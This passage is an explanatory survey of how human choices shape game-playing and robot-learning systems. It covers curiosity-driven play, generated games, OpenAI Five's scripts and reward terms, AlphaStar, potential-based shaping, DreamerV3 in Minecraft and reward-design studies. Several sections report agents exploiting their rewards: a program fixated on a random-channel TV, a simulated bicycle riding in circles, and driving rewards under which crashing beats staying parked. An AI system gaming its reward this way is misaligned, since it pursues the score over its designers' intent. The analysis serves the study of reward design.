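Their program still scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games when φ learned to focus on what the program could control, and in 70% when φ was a fixed random network. In Super Mario Bros., a version that ran 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. Curiosity can lead to points in Breakout, for example, because each hit removes a brick and makes the pattern on the screen less familiar, while losing the last life brings back the starting wall, which the program has already learned to predict.

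Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity-driven learning works in games because game designers are good at guiding players from one new thing to the next. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't separate this explanation from others. They compared curiosity with random play, which is a low standard, and in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity did not lead to good play. Some of the benefit may come from the simple convention that failing sends the player back to the beginning, rather than from a carefully planned sequence of challenges.

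Games also leave out a problem that is easy to create elsewhere, which is that randomness can distract a program rewarded for seeing what it cannot predict. Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave such a program an action that switched it to a random channel. The program could never predict the next picture, so it kept earning rewards from the television and took much longer to learn to reach the goal. The researchers had to create this problem themselves because they had not seen it in the games.

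### Do games made for people suit machines?

Some qualities that people like in games, such as a close contest, should help almost any learner. If the first player wins half the games, each result carries one bit of information. If the first player wins 90%, the average falls to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, because most results are predictable. Consistent graphics and a steady supply of new situations seem to help too. Pollack and Blair made a similar argument about backgammon.

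Other features, such as a picture of a key, help only human players. A commercially designed game can be very hard for a program. MuZero, for example, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Dubey and colleagues modelled their own game on the exploration problems in Montezuma's Revenge.

None of these experiments compared games that people had selected with games that nobody had. Computer-designed games seem like a natural source for that comparison. Browne and Maire (2010) describe Ludi in *Evolutionary Game Design*. The program combines and mutates the rules of existing games, then has computer players test the results. They note that inventing new games is easy, but predicting which ones will interest people is harder.

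According to Browne's slides, Ludi started from 79 games and produced 1,389 with valid rules, of which 19 were playable. The best known is Yavalath, in which players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. A publisher released the game in 2009, and users of the website BoardGameGeek later ranked it 99th among more than 4,300 abstract games. Browne reports that an experienced human designer had tried a similar idea but never found rules that worked.

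The program Ludi found a good game, Yavalath, but human taste guided its search. Ludi started from existing games and scored the playable games it generated using criteria that Browne had matched to people's ratings.

Todd and colleagues' system, GAVEL, avoids ratings but uses human games in other ways. It takes a language model already trained on computer code, trains it further on 574 games from the Ludii collection, and uses it to rewrite parts of 14 others. GAVEL rejects a new game if one side's win rate is more than 50 percentage points higher than the other's in random play, or if players have a real choice of moves less than half the time. Search programs then play the remaining games, and GAVEL scores each game on six measures: balance, how rarely it ends in a draw, whether it finishes within 50 moves per player, how often players have a choice, how much of the board they use, and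 how often a searching player beats a random one.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the six, so a single low score reduces it sharply. A game with five scores of 1 and one of 0.1 gets 6 / (5 + 10) = 0.4, while an ordinary average would be 0.85. In three runs, GAVEL produced an average of about 118 distinct games that passed its basic tests, about 27 of them in areas of the design space that no Ludii game occupied. Todd and colleagues still relied on expert players to pick out the interesting games, which included a version of Yavalath with the capturing rule from Go.

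GAVEL's last test gives a game a high score if tree search beats random play, so the system favours games that suit programs like AlphaZero. If AlphaZero learned these games easily, nobody could tell whether that reflected a general ability or the way GAVEL selected them.

A proper control would need rules that nobody had selected for being fair, interesting or easy to search. Researchers could generate rule sets at random, rejecting only those whose games never end or always give the same result, and match the rest with human games on board size, number of legal moves and typical length. They would then train the same program on both groups with the same computing power. They would also have to tune it equally thoroughly for both, since settings chosen for chess and Go might favour similar games. Strength ratings from different games are not comparable, so the games would need to be small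 enough for a computer to solve. Researchers could then measure how quickly the program approached perfect play in each game.

The language for writing random rules would also matter. Ludii's units come from human games, so even random combinations of them would contain moves such as hopping and sliding. Completely arbitrary rules, such as a random table of what each move does in each position, would have no patterns for any method to learn, as in Wolpert's theorem. The useful comparison would use rules that have patterns but that no player has ever chosen.

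### What the rules of a game say about its players

Someone who studied many human games could make reasonable guesses about the species that plays them. Tromp and Taylor's version of Go has only ten short rules, and chess has six kinds of piece, which fits players with limited memories. Half the games of ordinary chess in AlphaZero's one-minute matches lasted 68 moves or fewer, which suggests a contest that fits into one sitting. Komi, the points White receives for moving second in Go, suggests that players like close and fair contests.

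Each guess is only one possible explanation. Short rules are also easier to pass on by word of mouth, and a small set of pieces is cheaper to make. The length of a game depends on players' skill as well as their patience. The rules also don't show why people enjoy a close game, how they feel when they lose, or what they want when they are not playing.

A program like AlphaZero is less able to make even these guesses, because it normally learns one game at a time, with no other games for comparison and no sign that anybody chose the rules. A game's formal rules also leave out much of what concerns people. Taylor deliberately excluded clocks, ambiguous placements and unfair advice from the rules of Go, because they matter only to players who get tired, have unsteady hands or might cheat.

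## OpenAI Five: scripted actions and a simplified game

The rules of Dota 2, a video game that Valve released in 2013, are far more complicated than those of Go and fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Each player controls a hero with special abilities. Weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps march towards the enemy base along three lanes guarded by towers. Killing creeps and enemy heroes earns experience, which makes a hero stronger, and gold, which buys items. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

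OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2018) wrote that the system used "no human data" and learned entirely from self-play, starting from random weights. That was very nearly true, but OpenAI's engineers supplied far more of the player by hand than DeepMind had for AlphaZero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes these handmade parts in unusual detail.

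### Training and results

OpenAI Five was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It needed this memory because much of the map is hidden. The final version had about 159 million weights, and five copies of it played together, one for each hero. Each copy chose an action every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a game. The system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it could still beat strategies it had stopped using.

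Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019. By the end, the system had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to OpenAI (2019). At its peak, the run used 1,536 GPUs to adjust the weights and additional machines to play the games.

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams. On April 13, 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some right after choosing heroes. Without the abandoned games, its win rate was 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

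### Inputs, actions and heroes

Unlike MuZero, which learned Atari games from the screen, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step from an interface that Valve provides for writing computer players. The numbers included the position, health and speed of up to 189 units, the time until certain events, and a small grid showing where the ground was passable. Berner and colleagues used this interface because they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and because drawing every frame would have required many times more computation.

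OpenAI Five received only information that a human player could see, but it received all of it at once, while a person has to move the camera and click through menus. Engineers also built some interpretation into the input. When an enemy hero disappeared from view, the input repeated the last known values, and scripts estimated a few facts that were not directly visible, such as whether a unit was attacking a hero.

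Leaving information out of the inputs also affected what the system learned. For a time, the inputs did not include the zones where one hero's shrapnel lands, which human players can see. OpenAI found that the system learned to walk out of these zones when its health dropped, but not to avoid walking into them.

To act, the network picked one of up to 30 basic actions, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell. It also picked a delay (4 options), a target unit (189) and a position on a 9 by 9 grid (81). Multiplying these gives

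30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080

combinations, though most are meaningless at any given moment. In the games against OG, heroes had between 8,000 and 80,000 real options on average. Hand-written filters removed actions that could not work, such as a spell that was still recharging. The engineers also gave teleporting its own output for choosing a target, because the network used it so rarely that lessons from ordinary attacks would have drowned out lessons about teleporting.

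OpenAI Five played a smaller version of the game than people do. It could handle 17 of the 117 heroes, which allows 6,188 different teams instead of about 168 million. To avoid extra engineering, OpenAI also removed a power-up and three items that let a player control several units at once.

Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the small hero pool early in training and found that learning with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. They suggested that a full run with 80 might need about 20% more time. However, in a longer trial, OpenAI trained with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, and play with the new heroes reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players. OpenAI judged that it was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG, and had not found out why. A larger pool is possible in this kind of game. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with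 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported beating top players of a similar game, Honor of Kings, with a pool of 40 heroes. That system used several additional training techniques, including a curriculum.

With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible match-ups, few enough that OpenAI could have the network estimate its chance of winning each one. Before a game, a separate program used these estimates in a search to choose heroes, assuming that the opponent would always make the best reply. OpenAI Five did not search during the game itself.

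### What the scripts decided

Four kinds of decision never reached the network in the final version:

- Each hero improved its spells in a fixed order.
- Each hero bought items from a fixed list, and a simple rule kept it stocked with healing and other single-use items.
- A rule kept roughly the most valuable items in the slots where a hero could use them.
- Another set of rules controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes.

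These scripts contain a good deal of human experience. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen for Dota 2 guides and for builds, which are plans for which items to buy or spells to improve. By human custom, the poorest hero buys the items that only one hero needs to buy for the whole team. The script followed this custom, using the network's prediction of which hero would be poorest.

The item script also means that the training was not strictly free of human data. OpenAI varied the shopping lists during training so that the network would meet opponents with unfamiliar equipment, and it drew the extra items from statistics on what people buy for each hero when they play. These statistics contain very little information about how to play, and Berner and colleagues note that nothing else in the system relied on data from human games.

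Most of the scripts remained for historical reasons. The project began with the network controlling a few actions, and the engineers gave it control of more over time. Each transfer took work and could fail, because the network might try a new action a few times, perform badly and never use it again.

When the engineers moved control of "buyback", which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, from a script to the network, the network at first used it worse than the script had. Because both sides in the training games were now misusing buyback, the system began adapting its whole strategy to such games, and its general skill fell. The engineers solved this by slowly raising the share of training games in which the network controlled buyback from none to all.

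The network therefore learned to make one of the scripted decisions, buyback. Berner and colleagues believed that the system would eventually play better without the other scripts too, but saw no need to remove them once it was superhuman. They did not report how much those scripts helped or hurt its play.

### Randomised training games

OpenAI also changed the training games to steer what the system would discover. Heroes started with random variations in level, gold, speed and other properties. The idea came from an earlier program for one-against-one games, which in March 2017 beat other programs but played poorly against people. After OpenAI randomised its training, it began to beat people too. When a human tester later kept beating it, OpenAI increased the randomisation and the tester started to lose. The program never trained on the tester's games, but OpenAI changed its training because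 of their results.

OpenAI also changed Roshan, a powerful monster that guards valuable rewards. Early versions of OpenAI Five were too weak to kill it, so they learned to avoid it and would keep avoiding it after they had become strong enough. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value, so that it was easy to kill in some training games.

The system tended to send all five heroes down one lane, so the engineers assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. In a later test, removing this feature made little difference.

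### The reward and "team spirit"

OpenAI used reward shaping so that the system would not have to learn from the result of a 20,000-step game alone. Team members wrote the reward function at the start of the project, based on their own familiarity with the game, and made only minor adjustments afterwards. These are its main terms:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
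| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero |
| Damaging the enemy's ancient | 5 × share of its health | Every hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero that gains it |
| Change in own health | Up to 2 for the full range | The hero affected |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
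| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that kills |
| Last hit (the final blow on a creep) | −0.16 | The hero that strikes it |

The last two entries, for kills and last hits, are negative because both also bring rewards through gold and experience, and the total would otherwise be too large.

Suppose a hero kills an enemy hero, gets a last hit and finishes off one of the outermost towers, all near the start of a game. Berner and colleagues don't give the gold and experience for a kill, so assume 300 of each. They put the total for a last hit at about 0.4. They also subtract the other team's average reward from each hero's own. The enemy's death costs that team 1 point, or 0.2 per hero, so subtracting it adds 0.2 to everyone on the winning side of the fight. Ignoring changes in health and other small terms, the rewards are:

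| | Hero that acts | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Kill: (300 × 0.006) + (300 × 0.002) − 0.6 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Last hit | 0.40 | 0 |
| Tower | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Enemy's average loss | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 4.65 | 2.45 |

"Team spirit", written τ (tau), then determines how much the heroes share:

final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

The team average is (4.65 + 4 × 2.45) / 5 = 2.89. With τ at 0, each hero keeps its own total; at 0.3, the acting hero gets 4.12 and each teammate 2.58; at 1, all five get 2.89. OpenAI started training with τ at 0.3 and ended at 1. Tests of early training supported starting low, because a hero learns basic fighting faster when its reward depends mainly on its own actions.

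Finally, every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that late events would otherwise dominate. At the 30-minute mark, the shared reward of 2.89 would be worth only 0.62, while the reward for winning would still be 5.

OpenAI tested how much the shaped reward mattered by training a version that was rewarded only for the final result. It rated players with TrueSkill, a scale on which random play scores 0, a simple scripted player scores about 100, and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The version without shaping reached 155, which surprised Berner and colleagues, while the version that beat OG was rated 254. The unshaped version needed much more practice than the shaped one to reach the same rating, and it was good at coordinated fights late in the game but weaker at the beginning. The experiment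 was too small to show how well a full-sized run without shaping would have played. In the simpler one-against-one game, a program rewarded only for winning or losing reached the level of semi-professionals, though OpenAI reported that it learned about ten times more slowly than one with shaping.

The reward shaping also makes similarities between OpenAI Five and human players harder to interpret. OpenAI noted that the system gave up its own safer lane to attack the enemy's, a tactic that professionals had adopted only a few years earlier. The system learned this without human examples, but it was rewarded for the gold, kills and towers that people use to judge how a game is going. Creep blocking, in which a hero stands in front of its own creeps to slow them down, is clearer evidence of discovery. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach it to the one-against-one program, but a two-against-two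 version left running over a holiday learned it without that reward.

### Changing the network during training

Valve repeatedly updated Dota 2 during training, and OpenAI found more things it wanted to add. Starting again each time would have been too expensive, so the engineers altered the existing network and continued training it, a process they called "surgery". To add an input, for example, they connected it with weights of zero, so the network played exactly as before. Training could then raise the weights if the new information proved useful.

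OpenAI performed over twenty of these operations in ten months, doubling the size of the network's memory, adding timers for when creeps and power-ups would appear, and introducing new items and actions. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (2019) describes the added inputs as "deemed necessary to master the game". People watched the system play and added what they decided it was missing. They also changed settings such as the learning rate when progress stalled, and kept the changes that seemed to work.

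To test whether the system needed this long series of corrections, OpenAI trained a new network, called Rerun, from random weights with the final set-up. Rerun took two months and about 20% of the computing power used for OpenAI Five, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The system's strength therefore did not depend on the particular history of the first network, which surgery may even have held back. But Berner and colleagues stress that Rerun was possible only because of what they had learned from the first run. Its inputs, actions and training schedule incorporated those lessons, which had taken people ten months to learn.

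The order of the changes could also matter. The item Divine Rapier, which drops to the ground when its owner dies, caused no trouble in the original run but made Rerun's skill decline until OpenAI banned it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the original run was unaffected because the item was added after team spirit had reached 1, which would mean that the engineers had accidentally created a helpful curriculum.

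### AlphaStar: human games with fewer scripts

DeepMind faced similar problems with AlphaStar, its player of the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, so it is unlikely to discover how to use them well. DeepMind dealt with this kind of difficulty by using records of people playing, whereas OpenAI used scripts, shaped rewards and randomised games.

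| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A network trained to imitate 971,000 human replays |
| Reward | Winning, plus gold, kills, towers and so on | Winning, plus bonuses for following strategies sampled from human games |
| What to buy or build | Scripts for items | Learned, with guidance from human games |
| Version of the game | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed | All three of the game's races, with no simplified rules |
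| View | Everything visible to the team at once | A camera that shows details of part of the map |

After imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players. It then trained against many past and present versions of itself, with a penalty for differing too much from the imitating network, and ended up ranked above 99.8% of players.

AlphaStar also relied on human design. DeepMind's researchers built its network around the structure of the game, limited how fast it could act and invented the system that matched it with opponents. But they did not have to specify which items to buy or how much a tower is worth. OpenAI Five used almost nothing from human games but a great deal of human design, so a system's lack of human data is little evidence that it lacks human design.

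DeepMind also measured what the replays contributed, in a smaller experiment on one map with one race. AlphaStar reached an Elo rating of 1,540 with all its uses of human data and 149 with none, below the 418 of the "very easy" opponent that comes with the game. This doesn't prove that StarCraft II requires human games, because Vinyals and colleagues removed the replays without adding shaped rewards or scripts. OpenAI came closer to doing without either human games or these aids when it trained a version rewarded only for winning. That version learned to beat a scripted opponent, but it still had the hand-chosen inputs and the scripts for items and the courier.

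## Reward functions in Minecraft and in simulated walking robots

OpenAI Five earned rewards for gold, kills and towers because its designers expected these to lead to wins. Such bonuses can speed up learning, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a type of bonus that avoids this change. Its theorem also helps to distinguish bonuses that only guide a system towards a goal from bonuses that change the goal.

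### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for states that look more promising. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the usual discount on future rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and the other way round.

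The theorem works because the bonuses cancel. Over a run that starts in state s₀ and never ends, they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total bonus depends only on the starting state. That state is the same for every policy, so the bonus can't change how policies rank.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives the example of a bicycle on a line of four positions, with a goal beyond the last. Each move between positions costs 1 point, the move into the goal earns 100, and γ is 1. A designer who wants the learner to find the goal sooner could add 3 points for every move forward, or could give the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well:

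| | Move forward | Move back | One move forward and one back | Direct trip from the first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| 3 points for each forward move | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Potentials | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the simple bonus, the learner earns a point each time it goes forward and back, so it always gains by putting off the goal. Potentials prevent this because a move back cancels the bonus for the move forward. Every trip from the first position to the goal, direct or not, then earns 9 points more than it would with no bonus.

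In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

When γ is below 1, a loop can earn positive bonuses even if they are calculated from potentials. For example, if γ is 0.9 and every state has a potential of −10, each move earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, including moves in a circle. But the discounted bonuses add up to 10 on every endless route, so circling has no advantage, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

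By the theorem, potentials leave the goal unchanged, but they can still contain a great deal of human knowledge. The ideal potential for a state is its true value, the total reward that the best policy would earn from there, and a learner given those potentials would have little left to discover. Ng and colleagues tested an approximation on a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square ten steps away had a potential of −12.5.

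Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its first estimates of value. In effect, the designer is giving the learner rough estimates to start from.

### Twelve milestones on the way to a diamond

In the video game Minecraft, players gather materials in a randomly generated world and craft them into tools. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, and a player needs a series of tools to mine one. DreamerV3, a program from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, was the first to collect diamonds from scratch without human data, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

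DreamerV3 trains three networks together. A world model predicts what will happen after each action, a "critic" estimates how much reward will follow, and an "actor" chooses the actions. The actor and critic are trained on short sequences that the world model generates. Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 doesn't search ahead when it plays, and its model learns mostly from reconstructing its observations, not from predicting rewards. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for Minecraft as for more than 150 other tasks.

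The reward came from an earlier Minecraft competition. The program earned 1 point the first time in each episode that it obtained each of twelve items, grouped here by material:

- Wood: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table and a pickaxe
- Stone: cobblestone, a pickaxe and a furnace
- Iron: ore, an ingot and a pickaxe
- Diamond: the diamond itself

It also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each one it recovered. In the preprint, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, said they had not checked whether the health reward helped. They also described the game's inputs and several changes to the game, some of which fixed problems that people had found by playing it:

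- Blocks broke faster than normal, because a program that picks its actions partly at random would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps in a row.
- The program could craft an item with a single action.
- The jump key stayed down for a fifth of a second, long enough to make the character jump.
- Episodes no longer ended when diamond ore broke, which had often happened before the player could pick up the diamond.
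- Besides a small image of the scene, the program received its health, hunger and breath levels, a count of every item it held and the highest count so far in the episode. The highest counts showed which milestones it had reached.

In all ten training runs, DreamerV3 found a diamond within 100 million steps, equal to about 58 days of play at normal speed. Each run took about nine days on one GPU. By the end, DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points, while three other learning methods with the same rewards averaged between 5.1 and 7.1 and never found a diamond. But DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. An episode lasts up to 30 minutes, and expert players find a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American (2025).

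The other methods also had the milestone rewards and still failed, so the milestones were not enough to make the task easy. The comparison doesn't show how much they helped, because no method had to learn without them. The discount suggests that they mattered a great deal. Hafner and colleagues set γ to 0.997, and the program took 20 steps per second. A reward 50 seconds away therefore kept only about 5% of its weight, and a diamond 20 minutes away kept less than one part in 10³¹. With these settings, a reward for the diamond alone would have had almost no influence on what the program did at the start of an episode. The milestones provided earlier rewards that were close enough to affect its behavior.

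The rewards also guided the program toward a diamond. Minecraft has more than 350 crafting recipes, and the rewarded items are those that experienced players know lead to a diamond. The program still had to learn how to find trees, dig for ore and stay alive. It also had to learn how many of each item it needed, because only the first plank earned a point, even though later items require several planks.

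Rewarding each item only once prevents the bicycle's problem, since the program can't keep collecting points by chopping down trees. The rewards are close to potential-based ones in which a state's potential is the number of milestones reached, but not identical, because episodes can end at different milestones and the final potential then doesn't cancel out. For example, a policy that always gets the iron pickaxe and then stays safe scores 11 points without ever finding a diamond. That is more than the average of (12 + 5) / 2 = 8.5 points for a policy that finds a diamond half the time and otherwise dies after five milestones.

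DreamerV3 therefore supports the claim that a program can learn this task without recordings of people, but its designers gave it considerable guidance. Hafner and colleagues also say that it learned without a curriculum. That is true in that, unlike an earlier system, it had no procedure that adjusted its tasks as it improved, but the milestones served some of the same purpose.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, does use human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes it as the first agent to obtain Minecraft diamonds purely from recorded data. It learns a world model from recordings of play and then practises inside that model instead of in the game. People again specify the intermediate tasks, this time through a sequence of prompts that guides the agent towards the diamond.

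### Nine terms for a walking robot

A program can check a Minecraft inventory for a diamond, but there is no similar test for good walking. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to follow commands for speed and direction over slopes, stairs and rough ground. They simulated 4,096 robots at once, and training took less than 20 minutes on one GPU. The reward had nine terms. Rudin and colleagues multiplied each term's weight by the length of a time step, but the weights below leave out that factor. A minus sign marks a penalty.

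| What the term measures | Weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the commanded speed | 1 | Does the task |
| Closeness to the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | Does the task |
| Body moving up or down | −4 | Keeps the body steady |
| Body rolling or pitching | −0.05 | Keeps the body steady |
| Speed and acceleration of the joints | −0.001 | Smooths movement |
| Torque, or turning force, in the joints | −0.00002 | Saves effort |
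| Changes in the joint positions the network requests | −0.25 | Smooths movement |
| Collisions involving the legs | −0.001 | Avoids knocks |
| Time each foot spends in the air, minus half a second | 2 | Lengthens steps |

The weights are hard to compare because the quantities have different units and most penalties use squares. The speed term is e^(−error²/0.25), so a robot that moves at exactly the commanded speed scores 1, and one that is half a metre per second too slow scores 0.37. Bouncing up and down at 0.3 metres per second subtracts 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, over a third of the maximum speed reward. The torque penalty has a weight of only 0.00002, but twelve joints that each exert 20 newton-metres subtract 12 × 20² × 0.00002, or about 0.1. A foot that stays up for 0.7 seconds adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and a foot that comes down after 0.3 seconds subtracts 0.4.

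Some of these terms probably protect the hardware, since high torque, sudden changes of direction and knocks against stairs can wear out or damage a real robot. However, Rudin and colleagues say they penalised these to create "smoother, more natural motion", so the terms also reflect a view of how walking should look. The term for longer steps is more clearly a matter of taste, because their only stated reason for it is that the result is more visually appealing.

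These terms did not fully determine how the robot walked. Rudin and colleagues never specified a gait, but the robot always learned to trot, moving diagonal pairs of legs together. Sometimes it also dragged a leg or carried its body too high or too low. They adjusted the reward weights until the policy met all their requirements, then transferred it to a real ANYmal.

The same reward worked without changes for an older model of the robot and for one with an arm attached. For the smaller A1, which weighs a quarter as much, the torque penalty was reduced and some other settings were changed. Cassie, a two-legged robot, needed an extra reward for standing on one foot before it would walk. Some of the nine terms are therefore useful for many four-legged robots, but a new type of body can require people to add another term.

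Ng's theorem could help engineers add bonuses that guide a robot's learning without changing its goal, but they seldom use it this way. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a running humanoid, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics relies on simpler bonuses without the theorem's guarantee. Earlier tests of potential-based bonuses had mostly used grid worlds or other simple systems.

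A potential-based bonus is guaranteed not to change which behavior is optimal, so it cannot impose a preference about style. If short steps are the best way to follow speed commands, they remain the best with the bonus added, and a designer who wants long steps has to change the goal.

### How designers arrive at a reward

Rudin and colleagues' adjustments were typical of how people design rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, mostly by corresponding with the researchers. Eight of these teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

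At least 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Staying in lane is usually right, but it can be wrong when a pedestrian steps into the road. In one racing game, the cars failed to find the best line around the track partly because their reward encouraged them to stay in the middle.

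Knox and colleagues also calculated the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives normally and then crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten publications gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of those nine the car that crashed earned more than the parked one.

A similar calculation gives the highest crash rate at which a reward function still favours driving. Suppose staying parked earns 0, a successful trip earns 100 and a crash halfway earns −50. If a third of trips succeed and the rest end in crashes, the average is (1/3 × 100) − (2/3 × 50) = 0, so this reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than two-thirds of its trips. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would favour driving by a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, by Knox and colleagues' rough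 estimate.

One of the nine was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A mild penalty also has a practical use, since a beginner penalized too heavily for crashing may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves. But the results show that people can adjust a reward until the car drives acceptably without noticing that the reward ranks some outcomes in an order almost nobody would accept.

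For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 specialists in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience or training in the field, mostly graduate students, an hour to train a program on a simple task.

The program moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

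The available algorithms could all learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger. Even so, 97% of the participants added some kind of shaping, and they tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. In the end, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one arrangement of the food and water. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
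| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to stay by the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at every step. If the program leaves for the food, it risks becoming thirsty as well as hungry, which earns −1 per step. In the hardest layout of this grid, food and water are nine steps apart, so the program has a 0.9⁹ = 39% chance of getting there without becoming thirsty. The values seem sensible as a ranking of how good each state is, which is how 83% of participants thought about the problem, while only 30% mentioned how rewards build up over time.

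Trial and error also fitted the rewards to particular learning methods. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with different discount factors and learning rates, and found that how the rewards ranked in one setting was almost unrelated to how they ranked in another. With one reward, the score was more than four times as high with a discount factor (γ) of 0.8 as with 0.99. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted another that did clearly better with some standard algorithm.

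The study used only one small task, and researchers with more time might have caught some of these mistakes. But it shows how much a finished reward can depend on what its designer happened to see during development. When people see a robot drag its leg and respond by changing a weight in the reward, their opinion of the walk affects the next training run. The published reward lists the final weights but not the behaviour that led people to change them. Knox and colleagues found no driving rewards with loopholes as obvious as the circling bicycle's, and suggest that trial and error had already removed such loopholes.

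Researchers have started to make this checking more systematic. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes scoring a reward by how closely its ranking of different attempts matches a person's. Adding a potential-based bonus to the reward does not change the score, so the score measures agreement about the goal, not guidance on how to reach it. But progress has been slow in driving, where *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concluded that designers still paid too little attention to how they constructed rewards.

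### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can also do the trial and error. *Eureka* (2023) describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4 writes reward functions as computer code. The system trains a simulated robot with each one, gives GPT-4 a summary of how training went and prompts it for improved versions. The resulting rewards did at least as well as human-written rewards on every task in one standard set and on 15 of 20 tasks requiring skilful hand movements. Rewards written by the older GPT-3.5 did worse but still matched or beat the human-written ones on most tasks in the first set.

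This brings human text back into training indirectly. The network that controls the robot is not trained on records of human behaviour, but GPT-4 learned from a vast amount of human writing and code before it wrote the reward. A developer could truthfully say that the robot learned only from its own attempts, even though the reward for those attempts depended on human data.

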